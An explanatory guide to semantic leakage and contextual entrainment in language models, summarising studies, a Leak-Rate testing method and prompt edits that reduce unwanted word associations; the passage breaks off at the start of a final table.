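# How to reduce unwanted word associations in language model outputs

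## What unwanted word associations are and where they come from

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by predicting what comes next, based on text it has read. An irrelevant word in the request sometimes influences its answer. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", it produced "eucalyptus leaves". These answers come from real associations, since American school buses are yellow and koalas live on eucalyptus, but liking yellow is hardly evidence about a person's job, and people who like koalas do not eat eucalyptus.

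An *association effect* is any influence of a word or idea on the output that the task does not call for. The koala answer belongs to a narrower class that Gonen and colleagues named *semantic leakage*, in which the output moves toward the meaning of an irrelevant word in the prompt (the text a user gives the model).

Idioms, names and colours can also cause semantic leakage. Told that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and later stayed home because she had hurt a part of her body, GPT-4o filled in "ankle", though the idiom has nothing to do with feet. A story requested about a child named Coral included a seaside town, a basket of shells and playful dolphins, and a request for a recipe to cook in a blue pan produced one for blueberry pancakes. Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 short prompts of this sort and ran them on 13 models from 2024 or earlier, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's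 Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Every model's answers shifted toward the irrelevant word more often than expected by chance, and GPT-4o's did so in Chinese and Hebrew as well.

### How a word gets from the prompt into the answer

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as discrete units of text, typically a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding 2.3 to one token's logit therefore multiplies its odds by ten, and adding 4.6 multiplies them by a hundred. A procedure called *decoding* uses these probabilities to pick one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process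 repeats.

The model's *weights* and its *context* determine the logits. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers fixed by training. The context is all the text the model receives before it generates a response: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), stored memory, files, earlier turns of the conversation and the current request. The model processes all of this text as one long sequence.

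Components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier positions in that sequence to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in much of the research, has 1,024 of them. A model needs these heads to keep a character's name consistent from one paragraph to the next, but they can also carry information about "yellow" to the position where the model has to name a job.

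### Tokens become more likely once the model has read them

The simplest association effect involves no meaning at all. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model raises the probability of any token that has already appeared in its context, relevant or not. They called this *contextual entrainment*. To measure it, they took simple factual questions, put a short text in front of each, and compared the logits with and without that text. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", where the right answer is "orange", the four kinds of context looked like this:

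| Kind of context | Text placed before the question | Token to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The watched token became more likely in all four conditions and in all five models (GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B). Its probability typically rose by a factor of 10 to 100. In the random condition, no fact about mangoes or about English can explain why "Promotion" should become a more likely colour, so the mere presence of the token must be the cause.

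Meaning still affects the size of the rise. Niu and colleagues found that false statements caused a larger rise than true ones. When the question was about where Greece is, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". They do not claim to know why. When documents are added to a prompt, an off-topic passage that contains an error can therefore do more harm than a correct one.

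Even after a hundredfold rise, these tokens usually aren't the model's top choice, because they start from probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. In a test on national capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, a distracting sentence moved the wrong city from an average rank of about 1,757 among the candidate tokens to about 37, while the right city stayed in first place throughout. Entrainment can therefore be present even when the answer looks fine. It should matter more for prompts where no single answer is much more likely than the others, such as "He works as a".

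Ordinary text can also be distracting. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, put a true sentence before a question of the same form, for example "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before "The capital of China is". They tested 2,280 such prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. In 1,722 of them, the model favoured the right answer when the question stood alone, and the extra sentence cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by at least half a logit. The average drop in those cases was close to four logits.

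Some of these shifts produce wrong answers. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how often models' free-form answers were correct. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not trained to follow instructions, fell from 79.4% correct to 44.7% after a true statement about another subject, and to 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). The instruction-tuned version fell much less, from 79.2% to 73.0% and 55.3%. The figures for true statements are a better guide to association effects, because a false claim about Tokyo is relevant to a question about Tokyo, and a model that repeats it may only be accepting what the user said.

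### The pull of related meanings

Entrainment alone cannot explain the words "school bus" and "eucalyptus", which appeared nowhere in the prompts that produced them. Something must also raise the probability of tokens that are merely *related* to the context. Liu and Chu measured both effects in one experiment with opinion statements. As Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the boost to a sentence copied from the context shrank from 3.91 to 3.35, measured as the average change in log-probability per token. Over the same range, the boost to an on-topic answer that the context did not contain grew from 0.06 to 0.27. They interpret this as a shift from literal repetition in small models to a subtler influence of topic and style in large ones. If they are right, anyone who checks a large model's output only for repeats of the suspected word will miss much of the effect.

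Whether larger models suffer more or less overall has no single answer, because it depends on what one measures:

- Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost from a false claim about the fact in question fell from 9.69 logits to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97.
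- Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found the least leakage in the smallest, though the 3-billion model often leaked more than the largest.
- *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) looked at emotional tone that spills over from irrelevant wording. In the Llama-3.2 family this dropped by 16 points as the models grew eightfold.

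None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026, which are far larger and usually reason at length before they answer. Those models may still have the problem, but a percentage measured on a 7-billion-parameter model is not a reliable estimate for them.

### The word does not have to describe the person

A charitable explanation of the school bus driver example is that the model may be inferring the man's job from the one fact it has about him. If so, leakage is inference taken too far, and making clear that the fact is about someone else would prevent it.

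Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this directly. They wrote each of 246 irrelevant ideas into three prompts. The first uses a pronoun to tie the idea to the person the prompt asks about ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is"). The second uses a name ("Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"). In the third, the idea is tied to someone else ("Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"). They ran the prompts on nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

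Leakage remained high after Michael replaced Henry, though it should have fallen sharply if the profile theory were right. All nine models stayed well above 50% on the *Leak-Rate*, the share of prompt pairs in which the output is closer in meaning to the suspected word when that word is in the prompt (50% means no effect). Four of the nine leaked more with the mismatched names than with the matched ones.

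The same team then tested whether stereotypes also influence outputs in this way. They collected 124 things with a gendered association, such as a cosmetics store, a hardware store, ballet or truck driving. In the *direct* prompts, a person engages with the thing ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the *indirect* prompts, the thing is only part of the setting ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). After each sentence, the model had to state the person's likely gender. The baseline was the same prompt without the gendered thing. For the indirect prompts, this control began "Someone was walking down the street".

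When the scenery included female-associated things, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across male- and female-associated things, the indirect sentences caused a shift 73% as large as the direct ones did. Chen and colleagues also measured the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word in the four base models. By this measure, the shift from indirect sentences was on average 81% as large as the shift from direct ones, ranging from 63% to 92% across the models.

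The indirect prompts are stronger evidence of an association effect than the half of the experiment about shoppers. Most customers of a cosmetics store probably are women, so a model that must guess a shopper's gender has a reason to guess "female", and it is debatable whether that guess is an association effect at all. But almost anybody may walk past a shop, so it is hard to explain as sensible guesswork the nearly three quarters of the shift that remains with the indirect prompts.

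The controls are more questionable, because a street without a shop differs from a street with a cosmetics store in more than cosmetics. Chen and colleagues report that gender-neutral things such as a coffee shop also shifted the base models slightly toward female words, so part of the rise from 14.2% to 34.8% may come from the wording of the control. This shift cancels out in the 81% figure, which averages over male and female associations, so the main conclusion stands. It implies that a user who keeps the troublesome word but attaches it to someone else, or moves it into the background, probably won't remove the effect.

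### Three places an association can come from

A word in the user's current request may trigger an unwanted association, as may a word that entered the context earlier, through the conversation or stored memory. The association may also come from the model's weights alone, with no triggering word in the context. Identifying the source matters because a remedy aimed at the wrong one will not work.

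**Words in the current prompt** cause the unwanted associations in all the examples so far. The user can see these words and can usually delete or replace them.

**Material carried over in the session or in memory.** Many assistants now store facts about a user and insert them as text into the system prompt of every new conversation. A fact from months ago can therefore shape an answer even when the question contains no irrelevant words. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases in which memories from one part of a user's life should not have affected the answer to a question about another. The median failure rate was 53%, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. When the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, which suggests that the particular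 memories caused the failures.

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memory and question that would make models fail, and counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers went wrong, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The spread between models is more informative than the median because it suggests that developers can do a good deal about the problem. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes how stored facts make their way into answers in unrelated settings.

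A model's own earlier replies are also part of the context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort 150 real conversations and found that earlier replies had distorted later ones in roughly 14% of turns. In one case, a user moved a story to a new location, and the model confused it with one from earlier in the conversation. The 14% includes any case where an old reply interferes with a new request, not only word associations. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how a model's early mistake about what the user wants stays in its messages and can bias later turns, so that mistakes accumulate even as the user supplies better information.

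A **trained-in association** is stored in the weights and appears even when nothing in the context prompts it. Suppose GPT-4o had answered "school bus driver" to the prompt "He works as a" alone. Deleting the sentence about yellow or starting a new conversation would not help. The remaining options would be to override the association with an instruction, alter decoding, or change the model itself.

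Such associations come from the training text. Terra Blevins, one of the researchers behind the yellow and koala prompts, told Beeker in *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information* that models learn by predicting the next word and so absorb the correlations in their data, including human prejudices. She regards racial and gender bias as special cases of semantic leakage with worse consequences. She also suspects that instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, strengthens the effect, because instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. In Liu and Chu's factual tests, however, instruction tuning reduced the damage from distracting sentences.

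Even unwanted associations that start in the prompt depend on the model's weights. "Yellow" can bring up a school bus only because training has linked the two. These associations differ from other trained-in ones because they need a trigger in the context. If the answer returns to normal after a word is removed from the whole context, that word was the trigger, and removing it is enough for the task at hand. If the answer stays the same, the next place to look is the weights.

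### When the association is wanted

A model should use context beyond the literal question. Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top answers included "love" and "football", which are reasonable completions of an ambiguous sentence. When they put "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" in front, the top answers shifted to Spanish. The added sentence is irrelevant by the usual standard, because it contains nothing about Argentina, but it made it clear that the question was about a country's actual language.

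Associations hold the scene together in stories. Smilga gave models an opening about a freshly painted house and had them continue "She saw a". The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, put a tree in the yard whatever the colour of the paint. The 7-billion-parameter model put a ghostly figure near the charcoal-black house and a squirrel on the roof of the chestnut-brown one. The small model leaked less but wrote worse, and Smilga concludes that leakage is "not inherently negative". The child named Coral is a similar case. A parent who wants a bedtime story may be delighted with the dolphins, while a teacher who needs a different story for each of thirty pupils may not want them all to play on the pupils' names.

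An assistant that suppresses irrelevant memories can also neglect relevant ones, such as the fact that a user asking for a recipe is vegetarian. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore included 100 cases in which a good answer had to draw on the stored facts. GPT-4o had a failure rate of only 13% on irrelevant memories, but it failed to make full use of relevant ones in 53% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 18% and 2%. The two rates were only weakly related across all 18 models, so a model can do well on both, and a low failure rate on irrelevant memories may just mean that the model is ignoring its memory.

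The same sentence can thus interfere with one task and help with another. "He likes yellow" is irrelevant when a model is asked what the man does for a living, but it helps when the model is asked which scarf to buy him.

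## How to test for an association effect and find its origin

A single odd answer is weak evidence of an association effect, because the model might have given the same answer without the suspected word. Some men do drive school buses. The useful question is whether answers move toward the word when it is in the prompt and move back when it is not. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check this:

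1. Name the suspected word or idea as narrowly as possible ("yellow", rather than "the style of the prompt").
2. Write a *control prompt*, which is the same prompt without that word.
3. Run both prompts several times, each time in a new conversation, because earlier answers would otherwise become part of the context. Published tests often use ten runs of each.
4. Score how close each answer is in meaning to the suspected word.
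5. Compare the scores for the two prompts, then repeat the procedure with other prompts before drawing a general conclusion.

### Writing the control prompt

The simplest control leaves out the sentence that contains the word, so that "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" becomes "His favorite food is". A longer prompt needs a control that matches it more closely. One prompt by Gonen and colleagues begins "She went on a field trip to the zoo" and has the model name the print on a shirt that someone gave her sister. Their control keeps the field trip and drops only "to the zoo".

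Removing the whole sentence that contains a suspected word also shortens the prompt, and either change could affect the output. Replacing it with a neutral sentence separates the two effects. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* gives an example in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completes "The painting reveals". With no sentence before it, the painting revealed a hidden world of ancient civilizations. After "She received an angry phone call", it revealed a dark secret about her husband's past. After the neutral "She checked the time on her watch", it revealed a faint message that read "I was here". Both added sentences changed the completion, but only the one about the angry call led to the husband's secret.

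In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) used both kinds of control to study whether models reuse sentence structures. They had models complete "The student sent the" on its own and after an unrelated sentence such as "Roger is lucky."

Both prompts also need the same instructions, which can distort the scores. When Chen and colleagues put "Complete the sentence:" before their prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied conversationally about a third of the time, for example by objecting that horses don't eat the way humans do. A reply that mentions horses scores as close to "horses" whether or not anything has leaked. They switched to a stricter instruction that asked for only the missing words, and used it for the control prompts too.

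### Scoring the answers

For a handful of prompts, a human reader is the best judge. Gonen and colleagues showed annotators the suspected word and two texts and asked which text was more related to the word, allowing "neither" as an answer. The reader should not know which text came from which prompt.

A second language model can do the same job, but it may favour whichever text comes first. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) had models judge which of two stories was written by a model that was keeping a given word secret. Several judges substantially favoured one position, so Holtzman and West presented every pair in both orders.

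Larger tests use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These tests usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

It helps to remove legitimate uses of the word before scoring. A recipe for a blue pan may mention the blue pan, and after "The house was painted green", a model that writes "She saw a green house" is only referring back to the house. Smilga notes that such answers inflate the result. Gonen and colleagues deleted the phrase "blue pan" from recipes before scoring them. Another option is to score literal repetition separately from meaning. Pucci and colleagues did this by measuring both how many words two texts share and how similar they are in meaning.

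You don't need embeddings to classify answers that fall into clear categories. Chen and colleagues classified answers about a person's gender by looking for words such as "woman" or "he". When they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check 18,240 of these classifications, it found 57 errors, all of them gendered answers that the word list had missed.

Users of open models can also read the next-word probabilities. For each sentence, Chen and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the odds of a female word against a male one, and subtracted the same figure for the control. When a gendered thing appeared only in the background, the average shift toward the stereotyped gender was 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. This method can detect a shift too small to change the printed answer, but it failed on instruction-tuned models because they gave these words almost no probability at that point in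 the text.

### Calculating the Leak-Rate

The Leak-Rate turns these comparisons into one number. Each pair of prompts gets a score *s*:

- *s* = 1 if the answer to the prompt with the word is closer to the word than the control answer is
- *s* = 0 if it is farther away
- *s* = 0.5 if the two are equally close

For N pairs, the Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage:

Leak-Rate = 100% × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

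Suppose someone tests 20 prompt pairs. In 14 the word pulls the answer closer, in 4 the answer is farther away, and 2 are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the Leak-Rate is (14 + 0 + 1) / 20, or 75%.

A model with no association effect would still score 50%, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that the word influenced 75% of the answers. If some pairs always leak and the rest fall either way by chance, the share that always leaks is twice the Leak-Rate minus 100%, or 50% here. The rate also ignores the size of each shift, so a faint association with yellow counts as much as an obvious one, such as a school bus.

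A sign test shows whether 14 against 4 could easily be luck. It leaves out the ties and treats each of the other 18 pairs as a coin toss. Of the 262,144 possible sequences of 18 tosses, 4,048 have at least 14 heads and the same number have at least 14 tails. The chance of a result this lopsided in either direction is therefore 8,096 / 262,144, or about 0.03. With 13 against 5 it would be about 0.10, which is much less convincing. Twenty pairs can reveal a strong effect but will usually miss a weak one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rate of 60%, a tester needs about 200 pairs.

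These have to be different pairs. Ten runs of the yellow prompt and its control can show that those two prompts produce different answers, but they are not ten independent tests of whether the model leaks. If the control produces "software engineer" every time, and the embedding program happens to place that phrase unusually far from "yellow", the same accident affects all ten runs. It is safer to average the runs within each pair and count the pair once. Someone worried about one word should put it into 20 different tasks, while someone worried about one task should try 20 different words in it.

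A good remedy brings the Leak-Rate down to 50% and no further. At 30%, the word still shapes the answers by pushing them away from it. A reader can detect this *over-avoidance*. In Holtzman and West's test with GPT-5.4, the judge matched the secret word to the right story only 42% of the time, so anyone who always chose the story the judge rejected would have been right 58% of the time.

Shifts in opposite directions can also average out to 50%. For GPT-5.4, the judge was right every time when the word was "entropy" and never when it was "bracket", so it helps to look at individual pairs. It also helps to read some answers, because a model that gives the same dull answer to every prompt scores 50% too.

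### The first Leak-Rates

Gonen and colleagues introduced the Leak-Rate in their 2024 study of 109 prompts and 13 models. They ran each prompt ten times at each of four randomness settings, kept the text up to the first full stop, and scored it with three embedding methods. BERTScore compares two texts token by token, SentenceBERT compares them as wholes, and the third method uses OpenAI embeddings. The table gives the rates in percent, with the base version first and the instruction-tuned version second for the Llama models.

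| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 / 72.6 | 64.9 / 71.7 | 72.8 / 77.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 / 71.5 | 65.1 / 65.2 | 73.6 / 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 / 75.4 | 63.2 / 66.8 | 75.9 / 78.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 / 78.1 | 65.9 / 68.8 | 75.5 / 81.5 |
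| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 / 76.3 | 68.1 / 71.2 | 75.2 / 77.3 |

The instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions in all 15 comparisons, though for Llama 2 13B the difference was small on two of the three measures. Gonen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning rewards answers tied to the prompt because they seem less generic and more informative, but they did not test this.

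The choice of embedding strongly affects the Leak-Rate. GPT-4's Leak-Rate on the same answers was 61.2% with one scoring method and 84.4% with another, so two Leak-Rates are comparable only if they come from the same prompts and the same scoring method. OpenAI has not published how it trained its embeddings, and Gonen and colleagues warn that a link between the embeddings and the GPT models could distort the scores.

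To check the automatic scores, two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study each judged 109 pairs from GPT-4o and 109 from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B. For the Llama model, the human Leak-Rate was 66.7%, against 71.2% to 77.3% for the automatic methods. The human rate may be lower partly because people could answer "neither", a result the automatic methods almost never produce unless the two texts are identical.

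Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.68 between the annotators but only 0.39 between the annotators and BERTScore. Embeddings are therefore better for estimating how often a model leaks overall than for deciding whether a particular answer leaked. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* also objects that these scores treat single words and whole sentences as comparable. The Leak-Rate reduces this problem by comparing both answers with the same word and checking only which is closer, but the similarity scores it uses are still noisy.

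The effect also appeared in longer outputs. When GPT-4o wrote stories about children with 23 different names, the Leak-Rate was between 60.9% and 78.7%, depending on the scoring method. For recipes to cook in pans of five colours, it was between 58% and 74%.

Gonen and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for their main results. At these rates, 109 prompts are too few to produce p-values that small, so the calculation presumably counted repeated runs as separate evidence. The conclusion still holds when each prompt is counted once, since a sign test on a rate of 70% gives a p-value below 0.0001, and even the lowest rate in the table gives about 0.02. A more serious limit is that the researchers chose words with obvious associations to provoke leakage, so the rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

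The 13 models in the table are old, so the table shows how past models behaved. Chen and colleagues published the newest Leak-Rates in October 2026, and the most recent model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody appears to have published a Leak-Rate for the flagship models of late 2026.

The nearest substitute is a version of Holtzman and West's test with no request for secrecy. They told each model "Your word is 'X'" and then asked for a story. The judge matched word and story 97% to 100% of the time for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. But a model given a word just before a request for a story may reasonably take the word as the story's subject, so these figures probably overstate the unwanted part of the effect.

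### Do larger models leak more?

Smilga expected small models to leak less, because they may be unable to learn the associations in the first place. To find out, Smilga ran four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Gonen and colleagues' 109 prompts and on 720 new prompts about colours, with these Leak-Rates in percent:

| Model size | 109 prompts, BERTScore | 109 prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
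|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.2 | 79.4 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 billion | 83.0 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

The smallest model has the lowest rate in three of the four columns, but the rest of the pattern is inconsistent. On the 109 prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model leaks the most by one measure and the least by the other, although both measures were applied to the same answers.

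Much of the 3-billion model's high score comes from repetition. After a sentence about a cake with tangerine orange icing, it made the candles "tangerine orange" too. When the prompt mentioned a colour and asked for another colour, this model scored 84% on BERTScore and the 7-billion model scored 58%. When the prompt mentioned a colour and asked for something else, such as a job, the 7-billion model scored higher, at 88% compared with 70%. Smilga suggests that the smallest model's rates may be lower because it tends to give the same continuation whatever the colour.

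*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* contradicts Smilga on one of the same models. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had leak rates of 87% and 91% on two sets of prompts, higher than the 1.5- and 3-billion versions. Among the base Llama models, the rate on the hand-written prompts fell from 83% at 1 billion parameters to 69% at 8 billion. The prompts used whole sentences, such as "I missed the morning bus again", instead of colours. The decoding settings also discouraged repetition, which may have lowered the 3-billion model's score. Neither difference clearly explains why the smallest model leaked so much.

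Holtzman and West found the opposite trend. They detected no leakage of the secret word in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the judge was right 84% of the time at 70 billion. For Google's Gemma 3, accuracy was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. A small model may lose track of the word over a story of several hundred words. It may also be a poor judge, since each model judged its own stories by default. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 87% of the time when it judged DeepSeek V3.2's stories, compared with 78% for DeepSeek. Part of the increase with size may therefore come from larger models being better judges.

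Measuring token probabilities avoids the need for a judge. In the study described earlier, Kukreja and colleagues fitted a power law to the Cerebras-GPT models, in which the context's boost to a token is proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was 0.22 for a random word, 0.09 for a word from an irrelevant sentence, −0.13 for one from a related sentence and −0.33 for a false answer. A model ten times larger therefore boosts the random word by about 65% more and the false answer by about 53% less. The exponents had the same signs in Pythia, a second family of models.

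Their explanation is that larger models copy patterns from the context more readily but are also better at rejecting text that conflicts with what they have learned. A random word doesn't conflict with anything they have learned, so only the stronger tendency to copy applies.

Liu and Chu measured something closer to leakage of meaning. They put an opinion before an unrelated question and measured how much it raised the log-probability of a statement that neither appeared in the context nor answered the question. In all four model families they tested, the increase grew with model size, from 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest.

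Large models can therefore look better on a test that mainly catches copied phrases, and small models on one that catches related ideas. Size alone predicts little. In Gonen and colleagues' table, the base Llama 2 models rose by 5 points on BERTScore and fell by 2 on SentenceBERT between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Anyone who switches to a larger or smaller model should repeat the test with the same prompts and scoring.

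### Finding where the association comes from

A high Leak-Rate identifies a word that can cause the effect, but the same idea may also be present elsewhere in the context. Suppose an assistant keeps putting beaches into product descriptions, and the user suspects the word "summer" in the request. Three changes can locate the origin, provided that the user makes them in this order and leaves each one in place:

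1. **Delete the word from the request.** If the beaches disappear, the word in the request was the trigger.
2. **Repeat the shortened request in a fresh session**, a new conversation that contains none of the earlier turns. If the beaches disappear now, the trigger was in the earlier conversation, possibly in one of the model's own replies.
3. **Turn off memory and custom instructions**, the standing preferences that a user can save, and start another fresh session. If this removes the beaches, the trigger was in the stored text.

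If the beaches survive all three changes, the association is probably a trained-in one.

At the first step, editing the original message is better than sending a corrected one below it, because the original would stay in the context. The third step is necessary because a new conversation may include saved memories. Pulipaka and colleagues note that ChatGPT may save facts after any turn, while Claude may do so at the end of a session, so a word the user has just deleted could return in the next session as a memory. It may also be hard to guess which memory is responsible. In their tests, some of the worst leakage was from memories about education and formative experiences into questions about health.

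A single description without beaches is not enough to show that a change worked. If beaches normally appear in 60% of descriptions, two in a row will lack them by chance 16% of the time, but five in a row will lack them only about 1% of the time. Putting the deleted material back and seeing whether the beaches return is another way to test the change. If beaches become rarer with each deletion but don't disappear, the association probably has more than one source.

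A user can conclude only that the association was probably trained in, because they cannot switch off every other possible cause. Another word in the request may be the trigger, and the company behind a chatbot usually adds its own system prompt. A developer can rule out the system prompt by sending the request directly to the model without one.

The Leak-Rate cannot confirm a trained-in association, because the idea turns up just as often in the control answers and the rate stays at 50%. The tester has to count how often the idea appears over many runs and compare the result with a standard from outside the model. In Holtzman and West's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about a library in response to all 15 requests for a short joke with no secret word in the prompt. A human comedian would have more than one joke, so this association is clear without a control prompt.

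## Removing or replacing the words that cause it

If the control prompt gives a normal answer, the simplest remedy is to use it in place of the original. For example, a model that reads only "His favorite food is" can't be influenced by an earlier mention of koalas. Deleting the word stops it from making itself and related ideas more likely in the output, and requires no access to the model's internals. This works only if the word is removed from the whole context, and it doesn't affect associations the model learned in training.

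### How much one unneeded sentence can matter

The best-known measurements use school arithmetic problems. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues took 100 word problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added an irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne needs to know how many more tickets to buy for three fairground rides, and the added sentence gives the distance her neighbor rides to the bus station every day. They built 58,052 problems by varying the topic, person and number in the added sentence, and tested 4,000 of them, about 40 versions of each original.

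A perfect deletion would leave exactly the original problem, so deletion could recover at most the gap between the first two columns below. The figures are percentages for code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model.

| What the prompt contained | Correct on the originals | Correct with an added sentence | Originals solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example solved step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
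| An example split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| An example solved with a computer program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 5.0 |
| No example, only a request to think step by step | 44.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |

The last column is a harsh measure, since a problem counts as failed if the model gets even one of its about 40 versions wrong. The model could still do the arithmetic. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions for each problem with either of the first two prompts, at least one was right 99.7% of the time.

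Many of these errors are cruder than the koala answer, because the model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. They are still association effects, and deleting that number would prevent them.

### Replacing the word

Some words can't be removed, because the sentence would no longer make sense or the model needs part of their meaning. The alternative is to replace them with words that have weaker associations.

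Idioms are the easiest case. When Gonen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that a woman "gave him the green light" for a project and that he later mailed an invitation, the model described the envelope as "bright green to match the theme of the project". Saying that she approved the project removes the colour from the prompt without changing the meaning.

Names are nearly as easy to replace. Someone who wants a story about a child called Coral without sea imagery can ask for one about Anna and then change the name in the finished text. The name Anna may have other associations, but they are unlikely to involve the sea.

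Swapping one word for another is much less promising. When Gonen and colleagues changed the colour of the pan in their recipe prompt, GPT-4o changed the food to match. The recipe was chicken alfredo for a white pan, and it included peppers, tomatoes and paprika for a red pan, asparagus for a green pan, and lemon for a yellow pan. Asking for a recipe to cook in "my pan" would be better, since the recipe doesn't depend on the colour.

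For "He likes koalas", the usual suggestion is to replace "koalas" with a more general word, such as "animals". The reasoning is sensible, since "koalas" is strongly associated with one food, while "animals" is weakly associated with many. But nobody appears to have measured how much leakage this removes, in old or new models. The closest evidence is a variation on Holtzman and West's secret-word experiment, in which they gave the model a decoy concept to focus on instead. Part of the leakage moved from the secret word to the decoy. A substitute can therefore leak too, and it needs its own test against the control prompt.

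A general word can also imply something that the original did not. A user who likes koalas may be indifferent to cows, but a model told that he likes animals might plan him a vegetarian dinner. That inference would be fairly reasonable, but the user never meant to say that he likes animals in general.

### Moving the word to someone else

Keeping the word but attaching it to another person or moving it to another sentence is a weak remedy, because the word stays in the context. Chen and colleagues' mismatched names barely reduced leakage. Gonen and colleagues' prompts contain similar cases. In one, John likes dolphins, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave marine biologist as his father's job.

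Arithmetic problems help show how much removing or replacing words can achieve. In one, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. The model is asked how much Maria spends on soap in a year, which is $48. When the example was split into smaller questions, the model used the neighbor's ten-month schedule for Maria and answered $960.

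In Shi and colleagues' tests with the step-by-step example, code-davinci-002 got 68.3% of problems right when the added sentence was about someone connected to a character in the problem, such as Maria's neighbor, and 76.6% when it was about an unrelated person, such as Ada or Jack. The topic of the sentence made a bigger difference. The model got 63.1% right when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on a different one, which is still more than 14 points below the 95% it scored with no added sentence.

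Moving the word far from the end of the prompt might weaken its effect a little. Smilga noticed that the words at the very end of a prompt sometimes influenced the continuation more than the suspected colour did, but did not test moving the word as a remedy.

### One prompt in three versions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a birthday dinner and gets a menu full of eucalyptus. Here are the original prompt and two repairs:

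| Version | Prompt | Information lost | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
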